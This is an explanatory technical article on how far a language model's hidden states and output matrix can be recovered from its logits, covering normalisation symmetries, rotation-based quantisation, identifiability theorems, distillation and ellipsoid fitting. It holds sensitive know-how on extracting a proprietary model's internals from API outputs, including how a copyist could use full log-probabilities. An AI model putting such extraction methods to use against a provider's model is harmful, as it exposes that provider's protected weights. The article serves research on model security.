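In practice, programs add a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero, computing x/√(‖x‖²/d + ε). The denominator still depends only on the length of x, so rotating x before or after this step gives the same result. *GLF-Q* (2026) uses the same calculation to rotate vision transformers, which process images, without changing their logits.

LayerNorm restricts R because subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the all-ones direction. If a rotation changed that direction, LayerNorm would remove a different part of the residual stream and the outputs would change. Carlini and colleagues therefore require R to map the all-ones vector to itself or its negative.

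In three dimensions, the only rotations that leave the vector (1, 1, 1) in place are rotations about the axis along it, so one angle remains free instead of three. In d dimensions, the matrix can still rotate the d − 1 directions perpendicular to the all-ones vector, which leaves (d−1)(d−2)/2 free parameters.

| Normalisation | Matrices that leave the outputs unchanged | Free numbers | d = 3 | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
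|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | invertible | d² | 9 | 589,824 | 16,777,216 |
| RMSNorm | orthogonal | d(d−1)/2 | 3 | 294,528 | 8,386,560 |
| LayerNorm | orthogonal, keeping the all-ones direction up to sign | (d−1)(d−2)/2 | 1 | 293,761 | 8,382,465 |

The table includes the gain in the output matrix. LayerNorm leaves d − 1 fewer free numbers than RMSNorm, because specifying one direction in d-dimensional space takes d − 1 angles. At width 768, LayerNorm removes only 767 of the 294,528 free numbers.

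Even this small reduction requires the observer to know that the model uses LayerNorm. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert any LayerNorm transformer into one with RMSNorm that gives the same outputs and accepts any rotation. The conversion builds the mean subtraction into the embeddings and each layer's output matrix, so that the stream already has mean zero when it reaches the next layer. It also moves the gains into the input matrices.

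The rank test described earlier can't detect the conversion, because the converted model returns the same logits and so shows the same fall in rank as the original. The test identifies LayerNorm only if we assume that nobody has converted the model.

A transformer also has symmetries inside its layers. Each attention head in a layer combines information from different positions in the text by taking a weighted average of value vectors and multiplying it by a matrix. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that rotating the value vectors and reversing the rotation in that matrix leaves the head's output unchanged. For the common head width of 128, the rotation has 8,128 free parameters.

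The queries and keys, which determine the weights in the average, allow much less freedom if the model marks positions with rotary embeddings. These embeddings rotate pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on the position, and a hidden rotation must commute with all of these rotations. Only 64 free angles remain at the same head width. All these internal symmetries make the earlier weights harder to determine, but they don't affect the last hidden state.

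### Infinite data and perfect measurements

The two models in the construction produce the same logits for every prompt, so even an exact table of the logits for every possible text would fit both. Choosing prompts cleverly, adding biases to the logits or collecting samples of generated text doesn't help, because the service computes its responses from the same logits in both cases.

More or better data solves other problems but does not reveal G. If an estimate of the width is too low, more prompts or higher precision can correct it, as higher precision did for GPT-2 Small. If a service adds random noise to its answers, averaging many of them can bring the estimate of WG as close to the true value as the observer likes.

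The singular value decomposition leaves d² numbers unknown, but the construction for RMSNorm proves only that at least d(d−1)/2 must remain unknown. Carlini and colleagues show that, under some formal assumptions, the fixed length of the normalised states can be used for recovery up to an orthogonal matrix. However, they had an efficient algorithm only for recovery up to an invertible matrix.

### Rotating real models

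Engineers who compress open models use the same construction. They have all the weights, so they can choose a rotation and apply it. Ashkboos and colleagues call the property that makes this possible computational invariance.

SliceGPT makes a model narrower by deleting coordinates of the residual stream. The researchers first tried deleting the rows or columns of the weight matrices with the smallest norms, but removing just a few columns raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, into the thousands.

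They then ran sample texts through the model to find the directions in which the stream varied most. They rotated the stream so that the first coordinates held these directions and the last held those in which it varied least, then deleted the last coordinates. For LLaMA-2 70B, perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 3.32 to 3.69 when they removed 10% of the coordinates, and to 4.60 when they removed 25%. The deletion caused the increase, since the rotation alone doesn't change the outputs.

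SliceGPT uses a different rotation for each block of the network, so it needs extra matrices to convert the stream from one set of coordinates to the next. These matrices slightly change the network's design. *ReSpinQuant* (2026) also varies the rotation by layer, but replaces the full conversion with an approximation that takes less computation. A single rotation for the whole network needs no conversion. *ConQuR* (2026) explains that the layers must share it because skip connections carry the stream past each layer, and the layer's output must be in the same coordinates as the stream when the model adds them.

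Rotations are especially useful in quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Some coordinates of the stream contain outliers, values much larger than the rest. For example, suppose a program must store the vector (70, 3, −2, 4) using only whole numbers from −7 to 7 and one common scale. The scale must be 10 to fit the 70, so the program stores (7, 0, 0, 0) and recovers (70, 0, 0, 0), losing the three smaller values.

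A Hadamard matrix is an orthogonal matrix whose entries differ only in sign. Multiplying by it spreads the large value over all the coordinates. In four dimensions, one such matrix turns the vector into (37.5, 30.5, 35.5, 36.5). The program now stores (7, 6, 7, 7), and reversing the rotation gives about (72.3, 2.7, −2.7, 2.7). The first value is slightly less accurate, but the other three are no longer rounded to zero, and the total squared error falls from 29 to about 8.

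In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) moved the RMSNorm gains of three LLaMA-2 models into the neighbouring weights, as in the conversion above, and then rotated the residual stream with randomised Hadamard matrices. With 16-bit numbers, the rotated models had perplexities of 5.47, 4.88 and 3.32, which match the originals to two decimal places. The algebra proves that every output is the same in exact arithmetic. The matching perplexities can't prove this, because perplexity is an average, but they show that 16-bit rounding makes little difference.

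Quantisation changes the outputs, but much less after a rotation. QuaRot raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B from 5.47 to 6.10 when the weights and activations (the numbers the model computes internally) were stored in 4 bits. SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales coordinates without rotating them, raised it to 83.12. With QuaRot in 8 bits, the perplexity was 5.50.

Rotation has since become a standard tool. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches through orthogonal matrices, including reflections, for a version of the model whose weights are easier to compress. *PrismQuant* (2026) learns a shared rotation of the stream that can be merged completely into the weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. *LIRQuant* (2026) keeps the entire stream in rotated coordinates and adds further rotations inside the layers. *Activation Denoising* (2026) uses QuaRot's rotations by default when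 quantising weights to 3 or 4 bits. *TopK-Guided* (2026) instead rotates models to reduce computation by skipping some of their activations.

A provider could therefore be running a rotated copy of the model it trained. In exact arithmetic, both models would produce the same outputs, and a customer who recovered W up to a rotation would get the same result from either. Even a customer who found the exact weights on the provider's servers would not necessarily have the coordinates that training produced.

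### When rounding breaks the symmetry

Rotated copies of a model are equivalent at full precision, but not after quantisation. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied 100 random rotations to LLaMA-2 7B and quantised each copy to 4 bits. The best copy's average accuracy on reasoning tasks was 13 percentage points higher than the worst copy's. With random Hadamard matrices, the gap was still as large as 6 points.

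Liu and colleagues also measured the kurtosis of the activations, a statistic that is about 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when there are more outliers. It exceeded 200 in many layers of the original model but fell to about 3 in every layer after a random rotation. So the outliers depend on the choice of coordinates, and no one can tell from the full-precision outputs whether a model has them.

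Quantisation reduces accuracy less with some rotations than with others, so Liu and colleagues trained the rotation while keeping the model's weights fixed. Training took about 25 minutes for LLaMA-2 7B. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, the model reached an average accuracy of 64.0%, compared with 66.9% at full precision.

Coarse rounding acts on each coordinate separately, so it singles out the coordinate axes, much as LayerNorm singles out the all-ones direction. The proof by Carlini and colleagues assumes exact arithmetic and doesn't cover a model that rounds its hidden states coarsely. Such a model's outputs could in principle contain information about its axes, just as rounding let Chen and Gong find the common shift of the logits. But their method relied on rounding in only one addition, and the user chose one of the two terms. To find a rotation,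 an observer would have to interpret the combined effect of rounding throughout the network, or isolate its effect on the last hidden state.

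## Must two models with the same outputs agree up to a linear map?

The second model in the previous section was built as a linear copy of the first. This proves that some matrix must stay unknown, but leaves open whether anything else does. A quite different network might give the same outputs with hidden states that aren't a linear transformation of the original's. Roeder and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the outputs match exactly and the rows of the output matrix are varied enough. It can happen if the outputs match only approximately, as they do for any real imitation.

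### The proof

Suppose two models of width d have the same vocabulary and give the same probabilities for every text. For a text x, the first model has the hidden state h₁(x) and the second has h₂(x).

As before, the log-ratio of two tokens is the difference between their rows of the output matrix, multiplied by the hidden state. Choose d pairs of tokens, compute the d differences in each model, and stack them as the rows of a d by d matrix, A₁ for the first model and A₂ for the second. The probabilities agree, so the log-ratios agree too:

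A₁h₁(x) = A₂h₂(x).

If A₁ is invertible, multiplying both sides by its inverse gives

h₁(x) = A₁⁻¹A₂h₂(x).

The matrix G = A₁⁻¹A₂ depends only on the weights in the two output matrices, so it is the same for every text. If A₂ is also invertible, then G is too, and each model's hidden states are a linear function of the other's.

We can check this with the three-token model, using the third token as the reference. A₁ again has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The altered version's output matrix has rows (2, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 2), so A₂ has rows (0, −1) and (−2, −1). A₁ is its own inverse, so A₁⁻¹A₂ has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). This is the matrix G that produced the altered model.

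The proof doesn't depend on how either network computes its hidden states. One could be a transformer and the other a recurrent network, as long as both end by multiplying a hidden state by an output matrix and applying softmax. Roeder and colleagues list GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT (a model that fills in missing words) and several image models as examples of this form.

The same G relates the token differences, since A₂ = A₁G. Roeder and colleagues also claim that an invertible matrix relates the rows of the two output matrices themselves, which is too strong because adding the same vector to every row leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the earlier three-token model, adding (1, −1) changed the rows from (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (2, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The third old row is the sum of the first two, so a linear map that sends the first two old rows to the first two new ones must send the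 third to (3, −1), not (2, 0). *All or None* avoids the problem by stating the result for differences between rows.

### The diversity condition

The proof requires d pairs of tokens whose differences are linearly independent in both models, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This takes at least d + 1 tokens, because d tokens give at most d − 1 independent differences. With enough tokens, random initial weights satisfy the condition with probability one.

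*All or None* uses a slightly different version, which requires one model's token differences and hidden states each to span all d dimensions. The second model then needs no separate assumption, because the vectors A₁h₁(x) span d dimensions and A₂h₂(x) equals A₁h₁(x), so A₂ must have rank d. These are also the conditions under which the singular value decomposition of the centred logits finds the full width.

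Language models usually meet the condition easily because they have many more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and between 768 and 1,600 dimensions. An image classifier with ten categories and 512 dimensions cannot meet it, since ten categories give at most nine independent differences. A language model can also fail to meet it in practice, as GPT-2 Small does when rounding hides 11 of its 768 dimensions.

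### Do separately trained models agree?

Two models from separate training runs never have exactly equal outputs, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close the models' representations come to being linearly related. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a direction in each model's space such that the coordinates along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible across a set of inputs. It then finds further pairs of directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean of these correlations is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two sets of vectors exactly, and 0 if the two sets are uncorrelated.

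The cleanest test used artificial data with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations. A trained network supplied the labels, so a model of the same design could in principle reproduce them perfectly. Two such models started from different random weights, and after about 4,000 training steps a linear map aligned their representations almost exactly.

The second test used small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Given a patch from the top half of a photograph, each model was trained to pick the matching patch from the bottom half among distractors. The representations had 64 coordinates. The correlation between models rose during training, with more training data, and with more hidden units per layer, from 64 to 8,192.

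Roeder and colleagues also compared the four released sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They first reduced each model's states to between 16 and 768 principal components, the directions of greatest variation, because noisy directions with little variation can produce high correlations by chance. The last hidden states were much more strongly correlated between models than those of three earlier layers.

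This fits the theorem but does not test it directly. The four models have different widths and predict text with different accuracy, so their outputs are not equal. The theorem also covers only the last hidden state. For earlier layers, which the rest of the network transforms nonlinearly, Nelson and colleagues prove a separate, approximate result.

### When the condition fails

If the hidden states or the token differences don't span the whole space, the outputs depend on only part of each hidden state. *All or None* identifies that part.

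Let P_h be the orthogonal projector onto the span of the hidden states, and P_w the one onto the span of the token differences. An orthogonal projector drops a vector perpendicularly onto a subspace and leaves vectors already in it unchanged. If u is a token difference, P_w u = u and P_h h = h, so

u · h = (P_w u) · (P_h h) = hᵀP_hP_w u.

All the probabilities therefore depend on the product P_hP_w. *All or None* calls the rank of this product the model's effective complexity. This rank equals the dimension of the span of the hidden states minus the number of dimensions in that span that are perpendicular to every token difference.

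Consider a model of width 3 whose hidden states all have the form (a, b, 0), and whose three tokens have the rows (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The states span the plane of the first two axes. The token differences span the plane of the first and third axes. The projectors are diagonal matrices:

- P_h has 1, 1, 0 on its diagonal.
- P_w has 1, 0, 1 on its diagonal.
- P_hP_w has 1, 0, 0 on its diagonal.

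The product has rank 1, so the effective complexity is 1, although the width is 3 and each plane has two dimensions. The logits are 0, a and a. For a = 2, the probabilities are about 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, whatever the value of b.

Since b has no effect on the outputs, another model can replace it with any value. Suppose that three texts have the states (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0), and that a second model with the same output matrix assigns them (1, 1, 0), (2, 4, 0) and (3, 9, 0). The two models have identical outputs. In the first model, the middle state is halfway between the other two, and linear maps preserve midpoints. In the second model, the halfway point is (2, 5, 0) but the middle state is (2, 4, 0), so no linear map relates the two sets.

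The token rows also have a free part. Every hidden state has 0 as its third coordinate, so changing the third coordinate of any row doesn't affect the outputs. In this example, the parts of the states and token differences that matter both lie along the first axis. In general, they can lie in different subspaces of equal dimension. For example, if the states in a plane lie along (1, 0) and the token differences along (1, 1), the parts that matter lie along these two different lines.

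The main theorem of *All or None* covers every case. Two models give the same probabilities for all texts if and only if they have the same effective complexity and matching invertible linear maps, one for the states and one for the token differences, relate the parts of their representations that affect the probabilities. The other parts can differ in any way that doesn't make the span of the states and the span of the token differences meet in new directions.

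The two models can also have different widths. A model of width 1 with the hidden state a and the token rows 0, 1 and 1 gives the same outputs as the three-dimensional example. But GPT-2 Small can't exactly match the outputs of GPT-2 XL, because GPT-2 Small uses at most 768 dimensions and tests found that GPT-2 XL uses about 1,600.

The rank of the centred logits an observer sees equals the effective complexity. Their singular value decomposition therefore recovers only the part of the hidden state that affects the outputs, up to an invertible matrix.

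How much the free part is distorted in trained models is an empirical question. *All or None* points out that large distortions there would dominate plots of the principal components. Such plots often show regular patterns instead, such as parallel differences between related words, so the distortions are probably small. The paper also uses its theorem to show which linear properties all equivalent models must share.

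### Outputs that are close but not equal

These theorems require two models to give exactly the same probabilities for every text. A copy trained on another model's outputs can at best match them approximately. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that nearly equal outputs imply a nearly linear relation between the two models' hidden states under some measures of closeness but not others.

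The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If one model gives the tokens the probabilities pᵢ and another gives them qᵢ, the divergence for that text is the sum over all tokens of

pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The average over texts is 0 if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Training one language model on text drawn from another minimises this average plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model being trained.

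Each term in the KL divergence is weighted by the token's probability pᵢ, so a disagreement about a very unlikely token adds little to the total. But the hidden state is a linear function of the log-ratios, and the proof above gives the log-ratio of an unlikely token the same weight as any other. Two models can therefore have a tiny KL divergence and still differ greatly in the log-ratios that determine their hidden states.

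Nielsen and colleagues use this to construct two models. All the token vectors (the rows of the output matrix) have the same length ρ but point in different directions. Each hidden state is closest in direction to the vector of the most likely next token. To build the second model, they exchange the vectors among the tokens and move each hidden state so that it keeps its length and its angle to the vector of its most likely token. As ρ grows, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same token for every text, and the KL divergence between them goes to zero. The hidden states don't depend on ρ, so those of the two models remain just as different from each other.

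For example, a model of width 2 could have four tokens, *red*, *green*, *blue* and *grey*, whose vectors have length ρ and point east, north, west and south respectively. Four texts have hidden states of length one, each pointing in the same direction as a different token's vector. The second model swaps the vectors of *green* and *blue*, along with the hidden states of their two texts.

No linear map takes the first model's states to the second's. The states for *red* and *blue* are opposite in the first model, so any linear map would send them to opposite vectors, but in the second model they are at right angles.

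For every one of the four texts, the KL divergence between the models is

ρ(1 − e^−ρ) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ).

The divergence is about 0.13 for ρ = 3, 0.015 for ρ = 6 and 0.00007 for ρ = 12. The mean canonical correlation is 0.5 in all three cases, because a linear map can match one of the two dimensions but none of the other. For ρ = 12 and the text that favours *red*, the first model gives *green* a probability of about 6 in a million, and the second gives it about 4 in 100 billion. These log-probabilities differ by 12, but the difference adds very little to the divergence.

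Nielsen and colleagues simulated a larger pair of models of this kind. When they raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. They also prove, as a corollary, that if each input in a dataset has only one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss while their representations remain far from linearly related.

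### Does this happen in trained networks?

The construction proves that dissimilar models exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. To look for real cases, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations, so they could plot them. The images of each category formed a cluster. In one model, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

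The reordered clusters resemble those in the construction. However, the KL divergence between these two models was about 1.1, which is not small, so they are a better illustration of the corollary, that equally good models can have different representations, than of the theorem. A width of 2 also forces ten categories to line up around a circle, where their order matters a great deal, while a language model with thousands of dimensions has much more room to arrange them.

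A further experiment suggests that this problem is smaller in larger networks. Nielsen and colleagues kept the representations at two coordinates but gave the layers before them between 16 and 256 units. They trained 20 networks of each size on artificial data with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. Networks with larger layers learned more similar representations and varied less from run to run. This agrees with what Roeder et al. found on CIFAR-10.

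### Measures that do control the hidden states

Nielsen and colleagues also give a distance between output distributions that does guarantee similar representations when it is small. For each token, they divide its log-probability in each model by the standard deviation, across texts, of the token's log-ratio to a reference token. They then measure how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies from text to text. They take the largest variation over all tokens, and repeat the calculation with the roles of texts and tokens exchanged. Two further terms with a very small weight make it a proper distance.

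If this distance is at most ε, a dissimilarity score between the two models, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε. The score compares hidden states after multiplying them by the token differences, so it doesn't depend on either model's coordinates.

Unlike the KL divergence, the distance doesn't give less weight to unlikely tokens. In the simulation, the distance stayed near 1.32 while the divergence fell almost to zero. But the bound is weak for wide models. Since the score can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for width 2 and about 0.00012 for width 4,096. Even the CIFAR-10 models of width 2 were too far apart for the bound to apply.

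Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace this with a simpler measure. The squared logit distance is the squared length of the difference between two models' vectors of centred logits, averaged over texts. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (squared logit distance) / (dμ),

where μ measures how much the logits vary in the weakest of the d directions that the model uses. Precisely, it is the dth largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the logits.

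In the four-token example, the squared logit distance is 2ρ² and μ is ρ². The bound is therefore 0 for every ρ, so it correctly gives no guarantee, even when the KL divergence is almost zero. For a model that uses some directions very weakly, like GPT-2 Small, μ is tiny, so the logits must match extremely well for the bound to give a useful guarantee.

A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability falls below a floor τ in either model. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, τ can't be larger than 1/32,000, so the factor is at least about 14 million. A divergence of one millionth would still allow a squared logit distance of 14. Real language models give many tokens far smaller probabilities, which makes the factor even larger, so the bound constrains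 their logits very little.

### Copies of a black box

Engineers often use distillation to train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Standard distillation minimises the KL divergence between their output distributions. Nielsen and colleagues compared this with minimising either the absolute or the squared differences between their logits. They used five teachers for each dataset and trained five students per teacher with each objective.

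The first dataset was artificial, with 7 classes and representations of width 2. The second was CIFAR-100, which has photographs of 100 kinds of object, with representations of width 50. The third, SUB, contains synthetic images of birds from 33 classes, with representations of width 10. Each bird image also has one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The SUB teachers learned to predict both the class and the attribute, but the students learned only from the teachers' class outputs. The experiment then tested whether linear classifiers could predict the attribute from each student's representation.

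| Dataset | Student minimised | Class accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.58 | – |
| Artificial | absolute logit differences | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| Artificial | squared logit differences | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.48 | 0.52 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | absolute logit differences | 0.49 | 0.77 | – |
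| CIFAR-100 | squared logit differences | 0.49 | 0.76 | – |
| SUB | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| SUB | absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| SUB | squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The SUB teachers had a class accuracy of 0.91 and an attribute accuracy of 0.92. The students that minimised KL divergence classified birds slightly better than their teachers, but their attribute accuracy was barely above the 0.03 expected from guessing. Testing only class predictions would not reveal that these students had lost almost all the linear information about attributes.

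On the artificial data and SUB, the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise that divergence. The results therefore show that logit training works better in practice, but they don't compare students that match the teacher equally closely by KL divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models, which have far more tokens than dimensions and are where the theory applies most naturally. They also warn that a teacher's logits for very unlikely tokens may be mostly noise, which a student trained on logits would learn to copy. They acknowledge that other researchers have found linearly similar representations in models trained with the ordinary loss, which their theory doesn't explain. The early phase of training may push models towards similar solutions.

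What a commercial service returns strongly affects how closely a copy's hidden states can match the original's. Someone who trains a copy only on generated text is in effect minimising KL divergence, which gives little weight to improbable tokens, and those tokens rarely appear in the text. In the four-token example with ρ = 12, *green* would appear after the text that favours *red* about six times in a million samples. The copy could therefore produce text much like the original's while its hidden states were far from a linear image of the original's.

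A copyist who can get the log-probabilities of all tokens could train on logit differences instead, or skip the imitation and compute G⁻¹h for each prompt by factoring the outputs, as described earlier. They could also use these recovered states to measure how well a copy's hidden states match the original's. They can do this with canonical correlations without knowing G, because multiplying the states by an invertible matrix doesn't change those correlations.

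## How can the unknown matrix be narrowed to a rotation?

Factoring the outputs leaves all d² entries of the invertible matrix G unknown. If the transformer uses RMSNorm, the observer can then determine G up to a rotation or reflection, which has about half as many free numbers. This works because normalisation gives every hidden state the same length, a constraint the factoring step doesn't use.

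Here W again includes the learned gain, and h is the normalised state before the gain. We can take h to have length one, because W can absorb any constant factor, so the hidden states lie on the unit sphere centred at the origin.

### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

An invertible matrix turns a circle into an ellipse and, in higher dimensions, a sphere into an ellipsoid. The true states lie on a sphere, and the recovered states are the true ones multiplied by one unknown matrix, so they lie on an ellipsoid. The observer can use the ellipsoid's axes to work out how far the matrix stretched the sphere in each direction, and then reverse the stretching. But rotating a sphere doesn't change its shape, so the observer can't tell from the ellipsoid whether the matrix also rotated the states before stretching them.

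Carlini and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure in an appendix. For each prompt, the observer computes x = Uᵀz, where z is the list of logits and U comes from the singular value decomposition. This replaces m logits with d coordinates. Since z = Wh,

x = Kh, where K = UᵀW.

K is a d by d invertible matrix that the observer doesn't know. It equals SG⁻¹, so finding K and finding G are the same problem. The true state is K⁻¹x and has length one, which means that

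1 = hᵀh = xᵀ(K⁻¹)ᵀK⁻¹x.

Let A = (K⁻¹)ᵀK⁻¹. This matrix is symmetric, and every recovered point x satisfies xᵀAx = 1, the equation of an ellipsoid centred at the origin. Because the observer knows x, each prompt gives one linear equation in the entries of A. With enough prompts, the observer can solve these equations for A.

The next step is to find a matrix M with MᵀM = A. The Cholesky decomposition, a standard method, gives a triangular M. Whichever M the observer picks,

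(MK)ᵀ(MK) = KᵀAK = Kᵀ(K⁻¹)ᵀK⁻¹K = I,

so MK is an orthogonal matrix R, and K = M⁻¹R. The columns of W are combinations of the columns of U, which means that W = UK. Therefore

W = UM⁻¹R.

The observer knows U and M but not R. Multiplying a recovered point x by M gives Mx = Rh, which is the true hidden state h up to a rotation or reflection.

The angle between two states can be computed without M. If x and x′ are the recovered points for h and h′, then h · h′ = xᵀAx′. Both states have length one, so this is the cosine of the angle between h and h′.

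Carlini and colleagues list the assumptions behind the procedure:

- The model uses RMSNorm, and neither the normalisation nor the output layer adds a constant vector.
- The small constant ε in the normalisation is negligible.
- The arithmetic is precise enough to keep the states on the sphere.
- The states don't all lie in a subspace of fewer than d dimensions.

They drop the first assumption in a later version of the paper. The last one turns out to be too weak.

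### An example in two dimensions

Suppose three prompts have the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which all lie on the unit circle. Let K have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the same as G in the three-token example. The observer sees the points (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0.8).

A symmetric 2 by 2 matrix has three separate entries. Call the diagonal entries a and c, and the repeated off-diagonal entry b. The equation xᵀAx = 1 becomes ax₁² + 2bx₁x₂ + cx₂² = 1, and the three points give

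- 4a = 1
- a + 2b + c = 1
- 4a + 3.2b + 0.64c = 1

The first equation gives a = 0.25. The third then requires c = −5b, and the second gives b = −0.25 and c = 1.25. So A has the rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 1.25). The half-axes of this ellipse are about 2.29 and 0.87, the two stretch factors found earlier for the same matrix.

The observer can now calculate the angles between the model's states. The recovered points (2, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but xᵀAx′ is 0 for this pair, so the corresponding states are at right angles. For (2, 0) and (2, 0.8), xᵀAx′ is 0.6, which is the dot product of the corresponding states, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

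The Cholesky decomposition gives an M with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1). This M takes the three points back to the original states, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), but only because K is also triangular. Multiplying M on the left by the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) gives a matrix with rows (0.3, −1.1) and (0.4, 0.2). The transpose of this new matrix times the matrix is still A. The new matrix takes the three points to (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.28, 0.96), which have length one and the same angles between them as the original states. Any other rotation would fit equally well, so the observer has no reason to prefer one of these solutions.

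### How many prompts determine the ellipsoid?

The argument above works only if a single matrix A fits all the points. MK can preserve the lengths of hidden states that span the whole space without being orthogonal, as the example shows once we remove the third prompt. Carlini and colleagues use a different argument, which mistakenly treats preserving these lengths as enough to make MK orthogonal.

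The points (2, 0) and (1, 1) span the plane, but they give only the equations a = 0.25 and 2b + c = 0.75. One solution is b = 0 and c = 0.75. The matrix M with 0.5 and 0.87 on its diagonal then takes the two points to (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which both have length one but are 60 degrees apart instead of 90. For this M, MK has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.87), so it preserves the lengths of (1, 0) and (0, 1) without being orthogonal. Other values of b give every other angle between 0 and 180 degrees, so the two points don't constrain the angle, even though they satisfy the stated assumption.

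The observer needs at least d(d+1)/2 prompts, one for each independent entry of A. This is the same count as for the symmetric factor P of G: 295,296 for width 768 and 8,390,656 for width 4,096. The procedure requires this many points, so the gap is only in the proof.

The points must also be in general position, meaning that no second equation of the same form holds for all of them. Suppose every hidden state has a zero in its first or second coordinate. The states can still span all d dimensions, but h₁h₂ = 0 for every prompt, so adding any multiple of h₁h₂ to the equation of the sphere gives another equation that all the states satisfy. The angle between those two directions then remains undetermined, however many prompts are used, until a few prompts give states with both coordinates nonzero.

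As Khilar states, the system of equations for A must have full rank. In his example, a small artificial model, the hidden states lay on an 8-dimensional curved surface that spanned 40 dimensions. The equations had rank 820, which is full rank because a symmetric 40 by 40 matrix has 820 independent entries. So the states don't have to fill the sphere, as long as the surface they lie on curves enough to give full rank.

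### LayerNorm and the shifted ellipsoid

A constant vector added after normalisation moves the ellipsoid away from the origin. In the later version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues therefore allow an unknown centre c:

(x − c)ᵀA(x − c) = 1.

Multiplied out, this is xᵀAx − 2(Ac)ᵀx + cᵀAc = 1. To simplify it, the observer subtracts the logits of one prompt from those of all the others. The shifted ellipsoid passes through the origin, so cᵀAc = 1 for its new centre, and what remains is

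xᵀAx = 2(Ac)ᵀx.

This is linear in A and in the vector Ac, and it determines both up to a common factor. The condition cᵀAc = 1 then fixes the factor. The centre adds d unknowns, so the observer needs d(d+3)/2 points, which is five in the plane instead of three.

With LayerNorm, the normalised states are also perpendicular to the all-ones vector, so they lie on a sphere within a flat space of d − 1 dimensions. For d = 3, that sphere is a circle. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) shows that the gains g₁, …, g_d stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid and tilt the flat space, which becomes perpendicular to (1/g₁, …, 1/g_d) if no gain is zero. The constant vector then shifts the ellipsoid. The observer therefore has to fit an ellipsoid in d − 1 dimensions, one fewer than the model's width.

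Carlini and colleagues didn't apply the method to any of the models studied in the conference version of their paper. In the later version, they report that the method works on Pythia-14M, a small model with LayerNorm, and link to a public notebook. The appendix gives no error figures, however.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe a more detailed test. Their method for LayerNorm also subtracts one output from the rest, then drops one coordinate, fits the ellipsoid in the remaining d − 1 dimensions and restores the dropped coordinate. They applied it to a trained model of width 64 with a million parameters. The ellipsoid's centre and the lengths and directions of its axes all closely matched those given by the true weights.

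The directions of the ellipsoid's axes give the rotation applied after the stretching, which the observer can see in the outputs. The rotation applied before the stretching doesn't change the ellipsoid, and Finlayson and colleagues list it as the only part their method can't recover.

### What ε and noise do to the fit

The constant ε puts each state slightly inside the sphere. If the mean square of the coordinates before normalisation is s, the length after it is 1/√(1 + ε/s) instead of 1. With ε = 0.00001, the length is 0.999995 for s = 1 but 0.995 for s = 0.001. The length therefore varies slightly between prompts, so the points do not fit one ellipsoid exactly.

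The linear method sometimes failed in the experiments by Finlayson and colleagues because it returns the best quadratic surface of any kind, and with imperfect points that surface may not be an ellipsoid. In that case A has a negative eigenvalue, so no real M satisfies MᵀM = A. They switched to a method that allows only ellipsoids. This worked, but it slightly underestimated the lengths of the axes, as expected when the points lie inside the true surface. More prompts improved the fit until the error from ε dominated.

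The errors were below 10⁻¹⁵ on a randomly initialised model without ε. The lengths of the normalised states also clustered more tightly around one in Llama 3, which has width 4,096, than in the model of width 64. So ε should matter less for the large models that an outsider would most want to study.

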